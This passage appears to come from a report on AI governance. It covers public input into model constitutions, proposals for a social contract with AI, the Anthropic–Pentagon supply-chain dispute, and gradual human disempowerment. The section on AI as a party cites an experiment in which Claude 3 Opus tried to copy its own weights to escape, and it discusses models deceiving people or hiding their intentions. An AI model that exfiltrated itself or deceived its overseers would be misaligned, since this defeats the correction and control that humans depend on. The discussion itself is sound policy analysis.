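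Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that the comparison fails because the financial incentives differ. A doctor doesn't normally earn more by betraying a patient's interests, whereas a company that depends on advertising makes money by holding its users' attention and exploiting their data. Its directors also have duties to shareholders that would often conflict with loyalty to users. Khan and Pozen feared that Balkin's idea would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limiting the companies' size or changing their business models. Balkin answers that a legal duty to users would take priority over profit, as other laws already do.

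Events since then support the worry about incentives. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) notes that Altman called advertising a last resort for OpenAI in 2024, and that the company announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom to put users first, but generally only shareholders can sue directors who don't. Even a perfectly loyal fiduciary would owe its loyalty to users, so Balkin's account, like the argument from consent, leaves out non-users.

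### Bringing the public in

Developers have sometimes tried to consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers recruited 1,002 adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements on an online platform called Polis, and could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

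The software sorted voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. It then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

GAC stands for "group-aware consensus". The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution at the time. This put the cut-off at about 0.72. The larger group had about 65 per cent of the participants. A statement supported by all of that group and half of the smaller one would have the support of 82 per cent of participants, but it would score only 0.5, too low to be included.

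*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring only partly answers the objection, because it protects a minority only if it is large enough to form its own group. If 5 per cent of each group were firmly opposed and everyone else agreed, the statement would score about 0.9 and pass easily.

About half of the public constitution overlapped with the company's. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one small model on each document. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the two models did equally well at language and mathematics, and that people found them equally helpful and harmless. It also reports that the model trained on the public version showed slightly less bias in all nine social categories tested. Both models' answers were closer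 to the views of liberals than of conservatives.

The experiment shows that ordinary people can write usable rules for a model, but not that they governed one. The organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because such people had given confused answers in trials, although they bear the risks too. The organisers also decided which statements were irrelevant and rewrote the rest in a form suitable for training. Above all, the consensus rule excluded the hardest questions, which are largely what politics exists to settle. Participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty, so the constitution included neither view.

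Abiri complains that Anthropic proved public input was possible and then ignored it. That is slightly unfair, because Anthropic's March 2024 technical report on Claude 3 says the company adopted a principle on disability rights from the experiment. But he is right that the public had no comparable part in the much longer constitution of 2026. More than a dozen outside reviewers commented on it, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, notes that Anthropic itself admits the document does not flow from the governed. *In Claude We Trust?* (Shany, 2026) points out that the constitution never uses the term "human rights", although the 2023 version cited the Universal Declaration.

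OpenAI has gone a little further with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, that they mostly agreed with the document, and that the company made some changes where they disagreed. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to accept.

Abiri thinks AI suffers from a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to settle the principles AI systems follow. In his view, a better survey would not fix this. Publishing a constitution lets people know what a company intends but doesn't make the company answerable to them. His reasoning comes from an earlier article, *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), which holds that law has authority because members of a community argue about it, live under it and can revise it,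 and that judges belong to the community they speak for. A thousand strangers who vote on statements for half an hour and then disperse are only a sample of a community, and nobody has appointed them to act for it.

The article adds that an AI system can't supply the missing authority, because it belongs to no community. Its example is Delphi, an early system for moral judgements, which classified killing a tyrant as wrong but killing a Tyrant, with a capital letter, as acceptable. The example is dated, since current models are far more consistent and can explain their answers at length, but the argument about membership doesn't depend on it.

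Abiri proposes that bodies people already recognise, such as legislatures and regulators, adopt the rules for important systems, explain them in plain language and guarantee an appeal. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a more specific plan in which a council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training. The council would choose three model constitutions from those that companies, researchers and the public submit, and developers that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of them. If Congress created the council, it would have an authority that Anthropic's volunteers lacked. But it would control only how models behave, leaving companies to decide whether to build them.

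Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly for that larger decision, one that represents all of humanity and is independent of developers and governments. Its membership would match the scale of the risk better than any parliament's does. But because it would be independent of governments, no one would enforce its decisions, and Abiri's objection would apply to it on a global scale. It could still have influence if governments promised in advance to respond to its recommendations. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance in this way.

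### Could an AI system be a party?

All these proposals assume that the parties are people and their institutions. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. It does not claim that these systems are persons or conscious. It argues that they now screen job applicants, approve loans and direct the flow of information with little human involvement, and that laws treating AI as a product or a platform fail to address this power.

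To justify this, they would have to show that an AI system holds power separately from the company that runs it. Lazar thinks that a person's relation to a bot is still really a relation to whoever designs or deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence against him, since OpenAI did not ask for it. But a company can be responsible for something it didn't intend, as the owner of an escaped tiger is. A corporation can be a legal actor because it has assets to pay damages and officers who can be held accountable, and an AI system has neither. Until that changes, calling the system an actor may mainly help its owner shift blame.

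*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" between humans and AI systems. Sekatskaya argues that developers today in effect tell their models to accept human values or be destroyed. That threat can work only if a model values its own survival and humans keep a permanent advantage in knowledge and physical power. She thinks the first condition already holds, citing an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its own weights to safety in 35 to 80 per cent of cases under one set of conditions, and in 0.5 per cent otherwise. She thinks humans will lose their advantage as AI systems overtake them, and that the systems will meanwhile learn to deceive in response to threats. Cooperation for mutual benefit would then, in her view, be safer than control.

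Her warning about deception deserves attention, but a contract would also require the system to have lasting interests. It isn't obvious whether the contracting party would be the weights, one of thousands of running copies, or the version that replaces them after retraining. Humans would also need to be able to tell whether it was keeping its word, and an experiment in which a model hides its intentions gives reason to doubt that they could. Companies don't agree on whether there is anyone to contract with. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI, published in September, rejects legal personhood for AI, while Anthropic says in its constitution that it is "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status.

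The greatest difficulty comes from Sekatskaya's own premise, because if humans lose the power to control AI, they also lose the power to enforce an agreement with it. In Hobbes's account, people made a contract because even the weakest could kill the strongest. Hume thought that rational creatures too weak to make others feel their resentment could hope for gentle treatment but could not claim justice. If Sekatskaya is right about the future, humans would be in that position, so they would have to make the contract while they were still strong and give AI systems lasting reasons to keep it once they were not.

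An agreement with an AI model would also need someone to sign on humanity's behalf. A developer could already negotiate with its own model, but it would be committing billions of people who never authorised it to speak for them.

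## May a developer refuse its own government?

A company can have the right to decline a customer's terms even if it lacks the authority to make rules for the public. That right is harder to define when the customer is the company's own government and wants the product for its armed forces. Anthropic has been in a dispute over this right since early 2026 with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, and two courts have reached opposite conclusions.

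### From a contract to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing, for example, offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Department did not object to these limits at first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 a contract worth up to $200 million.

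That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before anyone knew what AI would make possible. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

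Meanwhile, officials were losing trust in the company. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic filed in court identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei assured the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

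On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Department's terms. If he refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work.

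A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from defence or other federal systems on security grounds. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael, who had written the four-page memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and told him they were "very close".

Anthropic sued in California. It also sued in Washington, because challenges under one of the laws go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court there. Judge Rita Lin in California issued a temporary injunction against the government on 26 March, and on 27 August she set aside the designation under the first law and the wider bans. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.

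On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had announced no decision by 20 November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a prediction on.

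The second designation remains in effect for now. According to Mondaq, contractors whose contracts include the ban must keep Claude out of their work for the Department, but can generally use it in unrelated business.

### Why two courts disagreed

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which accounts for part of the disagreement.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
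|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit, 2–1 |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
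| Did the Constitution require a hearing first? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Lin set the designation aside | The court upheld the designation |

Congress passed the first law because it feared attacks on military computer systems through a global supply chain. Lin held that it did not cover Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, accepted that she could reasonably find no bad motive. But he held that a supplier's motive doesn't matter under the 2018 law, so the two rulings can both be right about motive. In his reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if it has "noble intentions".

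Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts, so it should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation. On the majority's reading, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

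The text gives each side some support. "Extract data" appears in the same list without any reference to malice, which helps the majority. But according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every software supplier does that, so under that definition the words about sabotage and malice would add almost nothing, and the main limit on the law would be the secretary's judgement. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had described quite different threats.

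The courts also differed over how far to defer to the Department. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, contrasting the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company with the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority accepted Hegseth's view that a clean break was better than a slow review of each system that used Claude. Lin agreed that judges owe the government deference on security, but found no evidence in the record that the Department had considered a milder measure.

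Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. At the hearing in May, Katsas had said that AI in three months would be "totally different", so it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the next one, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

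This seems to be the majority's best argument. An army that uses AI depends on a supply of new models, and each one could come with new refusals. The Department does test every model before using it and could reject one that failed. Tests can miss things, as the audits for hidden loyalties did, but that is true of tests on every developer's models. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box".

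The two rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took harmful action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The D.C. Circuit accepted the first two but not the third. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Department kept expanding the relationship and acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

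Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for the company's "arrogance" in criticising it. In his memo, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Katsas's timeline shows that Anthropic's advocacy alone did not provoke the designation, but public criticism may still have made the government's response harsher, as the memo suggests. Lin was also reviewing broader measures, including Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. That ban looks much more like punishment than one limited to the use of Claude in the Department's own work.

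The rulings also conflict on due process. Lin held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. The D.C. Circuit held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. The Department had also skipped advance procedures that the 2018 law requires, but the majority called this harmless because following them would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

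That reasoning gives a company the least protection when the official has already made up his mind. An early hearing might also have exposed the mistaken claim about altering delivered models before anyone acted on it. The Department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, so it is hard to see why it couldn't wait for a reply. The Department's defenders can fairly answer that replacing software takes time even in an emergency, but this doesn't explain why it couldn't hear from Anthropic in the meantime.

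### The case for the government

Voters can remove the officials who run the armed forces, at least indirectly, but they can't remove Amodei. If a company's terms decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, someone who doesn't answer to the public controls part of the country's defence policy. Hegseth made this complaint when he accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. A supplier that obstructed the country's defence would also hinder the state in its first duty.

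The limits are also vague. Many people would call a drone that hunts for human targets on its own an autonomous weapon, but the US Navy's Phalanx guns can already fire at incoming missiles without a person choosing each target. An officer under attack might hesitate while working out whether the supplier's lawyers would object to using a system.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supported the government in court. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

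These are good reasons not to depend on Anthropic, but weaker reasons to say that it had a veto. Its limits on military use were terms in a contract. If officials broke them, Anthropic could complain, sue or stop supplying new models, but it could not see what the Department asked Claude or switch off a delivered model. The December conversation that Michael describes would be more worrying, because officials might have needed an answer in the middle of an operation. But he says Anthropic was discussing exceptions to its limits, and Lin found no evidence that it had asked for any wider role in military decisions.

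Hegseth's position also weakens the charge of a veto. He told Amodei that the Department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If one of them could replace Claude, Anthropic's refusal could not stop an operation for long. Otherwise, excluding Claude would deprive the armed forces of something they needed. The government can reply that a product becomes harder to replace the longer people use it, so it should leave before it depends on one. That is a sensible reason to buy from several companies and agree in advance how to change supplier, but neither step requires calling one of them a security risk.

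Alexander Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska make the stronger claim in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that technology companies owe the state their service. They say Silicon Valley grew out of research the American government paid for and prospered under that government's protection, so its engineers have a duty to help defend the country. They criticise engineers who willingly build advertising and shopping apps but refuse to work for the military.

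Palantir earns much of its income from governments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, AI companies do owe the state something, because public money paid for the early internet and the satellites behind GPS, and no AI company could operate for long in a country that couldn't defend itself. But owing the state a service doesn't settle the terms on which a company must provide it. Anthropic had hardly abandoned the armed forces, since it was already helping them with intelligence and hacking.

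Conscription, the most demanding form of national service, gives Karp and Zamiska's argument some support. American law has exempted conscripts who object to all war, but not those who object only to a particular one. By that standard, Anthropic, which refused only two uses, would not qualify for an exemption. However, a draft requires a law from Congress that applies to everyone in the same position, and Congress has passed no law obliging AI companies to accept every lawful use. If the government needs a product badly enough to requisition it, it should have to show legal authority to do so, and calling the supplier a threat does not establish that authority.

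### The case for the company

A seller can normally refuse terms it dislikes, and the buyer can then go elsewhere. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the Department would have had a very reasonable case for going elsewhere. He says he would probably have turned Anthropic down himself in Hegseth's place, because an army can't rely on a supplier that may cut it off over an ambiguous term. But he objects that the government went further and tried to damage Anthropic's other business because the company refused the government's terms.

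By this standard, Hegseth's announcement of 27 February was plainly a punishment, because it prohibited even a company that made boots for the army from using Claude to do its accounts. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is harder to classify. A buyer can reasonably tell its suppliers not to use a certain product in the work they do for it. But Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement and chose a rarely used security law instead.

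The majority doubted that this choice did much extra harm. It noted that Anthropic's value had reportedly risen to more than $900 billion since the exclusion, and thought an ordinary termination for the same security reasons would have hurt the company's reputation just as much. That may be true for Anthropic, but a small company that depended on defence work might not survive such a label. Knowing this, it would probably accept terms that Anthropic could refuse.

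Amodei's argument about the law is strongest on surveillance. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal, according to WFMD. If all of it were illegal, "all lawful uses" would already exclude it, and Anthropic's limit would add no restriction. So the limit matters only for lawful activities that Anthropic would still call mass surveillance.

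American agencies can buy data about people from commercial brokers without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, so Patel's claim that people have no constitutional protection for data they share with a company such as a bank or phone carrier is too sweeping. But the protection has large gaps, which mattered less until recently because no agency had enough staff to examine everything it could collect.

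Patel estimates what it would cost for AI to monitor all of America's surveillance cameras, which he numbers at 100 million. Processing one image from each camera every ten seconds would mean about 315 trillion images a year. At 1,000 tokens per image (tokens are the units of data AI companies charge for) and ten cents per million tokens, this would cost about $30 billion. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall by 90% each year, which would bring the cost to about $300 million after two years. His calculation leaves out the cost of getting access to the cameras, many of which are private, and prices may fall more slowly than he expects. Even so, legal protections that depend on such surveillance being too expensive could soon be very weak.

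The objection to autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability. Anthropic knows a lot about how Claude fails, and a manufacturer that says its product is unsafe for some purpose should be listened to. But the Department knows more about war, and can compare Claude's mistakes with those of frightened soldiers. The objection should also weaken as models improve, whereas an objection to mass surveillance would become stronger, because a more capable system could watch people more closely.

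Companies have protected citizens before by refusing government requests. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency wanted American phone companies to hand over customers' call records without a court order. In 2006 the press reported that Qwest had refused while larger companies cooperated. Congress later gave immunity from lawsuits to companies that had assisted the agency's surveillance. Qwest's refusal kept its customers' records out of the programme, at least for a while, but did not protect other companies' customers.

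Anthropic's refusal has the same weakness. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Patel expects that by 2028 an agency could run an open-weight model good enough to monitor camera footage. He still values the refusal because it helps to establish that Americans do not accept this kind of surveillance. It may have had some effect of that kind, since employees of OpenAI and Google, former secretaries of the armed services and retired senior officers filed briefs on Anthropic's side. A refusal cannot guarantee that the surveillance won't happen, but it can give other people time and a reason to object, as the South Korean commanders' failure to obey Yoon did.

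### If the politics were reversed

A company's right of refusal is easy to support when one shares its politics. Patel imagines that a Democratic administration wants to buy Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and that Musk reserves the right to cancel if the military fights a war Congress has not authorised. Patel thinks no military could accept this condition, even though it sounds reasonable given Congress's constitutional power to declare war, because operations would depend on Musk's opinion of their legality.

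In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. People who admire Anthropic's refusal may find Musk's alarming, and they can distinguish the two by how much control the supplier has. SpaceX runs its satellites from day to day and can deny service during a battle, whereas Anthropic has no such control over a model it has delivered. But if the military used Claude on Anthropic's own servers, this difference would largely disappear. Supporters of a right of refusal would have to accept that a supplier should not be able to refuse service in the middle of an operation.

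The test is just as awkward for the government's supporters. Suppose a Democratic secretary of war demands that a conservative company allow all lawful uses of its model, and the company won't let officials use it to identify gun owners in data the government has bought. The secretary declares the company a supply-chain risk and bars it from the Department's contracts. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the company's good motives would not help it, and training the model to refuse could count as manipulation. Many people who welcomed Anthropic's designation would surely call this one an abuse.

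Suppose a company refuses government work that most of Anthropic's supporters want done, such as investigating racial discrimination in the armed forces. Those supporters would have to accept that refusal too. If the right covered only refusals made for good reasons, somebody would have to judge the reasons, and the government would probably claim that role.

Patel's distinction holds up well in all these cases. A company may decline terms before a sale, whatever its politics, and the government may take its business elsewhere. Neither may use the dispute to gain power over the other's wider affairs. The company should state its limits openly, build in no hidden ones, and give the armed forces enough notice to find a replacement before it withdraws. The government should exclude the product only from work where the limits cause a problem. The distinction becomes harder to apply if only one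 company can supply something vital, because even an ordinary refusal would then give it great power over the state. That isn't yet the situation, since several developers are within a few months of each other in capability.

### Who should set the limits?

Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale or to kill without a human decision. Lin left the Department free to choose another supplier, and Katsas ruled only on whether Hegseth had acted within his powers. Neither had to decide who should set the limits if a contract does not, and an appeal about the meaning of "manipulate" won't settle that question.

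Contracts are a poor way to set safeguards on a government's use of AI. Their terms differ from one supplier to the next, the public seldom sees the full text, and a rival can offer to drop whatever the last company insisted on. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, and outsiders had little way of knowing whether he was right because they could not read the agreement.

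The Department's own long-standing directive says that commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Department can change it without asking Congress. The courts can enforce the Constitution, though secrecy makes it hard for them to review surveillance. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one programme because the challengers could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

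Congress could bind the Department and all of its suppliers at once. It could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to combine purchased data about an American, and make a named officer responsible for each decision to use lethal force. The armed forces would get one set of limits that no supplier could alter during a negotiation, and citizens' protection would no longer depend on one company's willingness to lose a contract. But Congress is slow, and it might permit what Anthropic refuses to do. In that case, Anthropic could still decline to sell, but it could no longer argue that the law had failed to keep up with AI.

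## What do citizens receive if the economy no longer needs their work?

An act of Congress can protect citizens from their government, and so can the government's need for them. Charles I ruled England without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots. Within a year he had to accept a law requiring a parliament at least every three years. Later in the century, Locke held that a government may not take people's property without their consent, given directly or through representatives, but a king with enough money of his own would not have needed to ask for that consent.

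AI could weaken this protection. If it ends up doing most work, companies will need fewer employees, and the state will need fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers. OpenAI and others have proposed giving citizens a share of what AI earns. The payments are fairly easy to estimate, but it is harder to say why anyone would keep making them once citizens had little to offer in return.

### Losing influence without a coup

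Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system rebels and nobody seizes power. They use the term for the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people these depended on. People influence all three deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but also simply because all three need their participation. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

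In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. If AI does that work more cheaply, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies start producing what those owners want. A firm that insists on keeping people in charge will tend to lose business to one that doesn't. In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on benefits or investments while a shrinking part of the economy serves them. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, so people struggle to afford necessities even though entertainment is cheap and plentiful.

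Culture has depended on people too, because ideas need people to believe them and spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. This did little harm, but a more practical worry is that people who get their news and advice from the same few AI systems might find it hard to organise against the systems' owners.

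The state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices, write and interpret its laws, and carry out its orders, including orders they might refuse. If AI systems took over much of the legal drafting and judging, the law might become so complex that citizens could not use it without an AI system of their own. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass and even to explain existing ones.

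The early steps of this argument are the most convincing, since firms already automate work to keep up with competitors. The later steps require AI that can do nearly everything, and voters who let it happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Millions of unemployed voters might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that companies would be using their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion at the same time.

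States sometimes look after people whose work they don't need. Most pensioners do no paid work and cost the state a lot, yet democracies treat them fairly generously, in large part because they vote. But pensioners are a minority supported by other people's work, and most of them paid taxes for decades. No democracy has yet had to support a population in which nearly everyone is out of work. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under an AI-dominated economy as a tail risk (unlikely but very serious) and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. That seems reasonable given how little evidence there is.

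### What oil did to other states

Some countries already earn much of their income without their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future AI economy to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its people. Such a government gains little revenue from educating its citizens or keeping its courts honest. Drago and Laine expect the same incentives wherever AI replaces labour, and they suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They also think these incentives could be stronger with AI than with oil, because oil eventually runs out and people still have to pump it and guard the wells.

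Political scientists disagree about how much harm oil does to democracy. Michael Ross, in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income and religion. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that bad government might cause dependence on oil, since a country with weak institutions might fail to develop other industries. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make a country more authoritarian.

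Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that, in their data, oil appears to hold democracy back only after governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. If Ross and Andersen are right, the damage comes from money that reaches the government without passing through taxpayers. That is a problem for proposals to have the state collect the profits of AI and hand them out, because doing so would make the state more like a rentier state. Leaving the profits with a few companies would avoid this danger, though it has others.

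People usually answer the pessimists by pointing to Norway, which was a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil in 1969. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 per cent and saves much of the money in a fund that invests only abroad. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund each year. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, put the fund at $2.2 trillion, or roughly $390,000 for each Norwegian, and say that its returns now contribute more to the national budget than oil does.

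Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse, but doubt that many countries could copy it. Other long-established democracies, such as Britain and Canada, also found oil and stayed democratic. But Venezuela had held competitive elections for forty years when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and oil money helped him entrench his power. Norway is also a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because most Norwegian adults have jobs and their taxes still pay for most of what the government does. Its example shows that a democracy can manage a fortune well while it depends on its people's work, but nobody knows whether a democracy would still do so once that dependence ended.

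AI may not enrich states the way oil has. Oil is profitable because few places have it. If several developers stay within months of one another and open-weight models follow close behind, competition could push the price of AI down towards its cost. Much of the gain would then go to customers, or to the owners of scarce things that AI needs, such as land, electricity and chips.

### The evidence from jobs

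So far, AI has not made most people's work unnecessary. A 2025 study of Danish records by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. But Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported in August 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers, while employment of more experienced people in the same jobs had held steady or grown. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 60 per cent of jobs in rich countries are exposed to AI. An exposed job may change without disappearing, so that figure is not a forecast of unemployment.

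These findings are a reason not to panic, but they can't rule out the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. An economy on that path would look healthy for years, though the model doesn't show that any real economy is on it.

### OpenAI's new social contract

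OpenAI's "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", published in April 2026, compares the arrival of superintelligence to the industrial changes that led to the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when American governments created labour protections and social insurance. Its main economic idea is a public wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that would invest in AI companies and in the wider set of firms that use AI. The returns would go to all citizens, and could be paid to them directly. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, welcomes this because the richest 10 per cent of Americans own 93 per cent of shares, so most people would gain little from a boom in share prices. But OpenAI's paper doesn't specify where the fund's money would come from, saying only that policymakers and AI companies should work this out together.

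The paper also proposes shifting more of the tax burden to capital. The Decoder lists higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on earnings from AI. *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence* describes another idea as a "robot tax" on companies that save money by replacing workers. This tax would be hard to apply fairly, because a bank that dismissed 1,000 clerks would owe it, while a new bank that had never employed any might pay nothing. A tax on profits would treat both banks alike and wouldn't require officials to decide which software counts as a robot.

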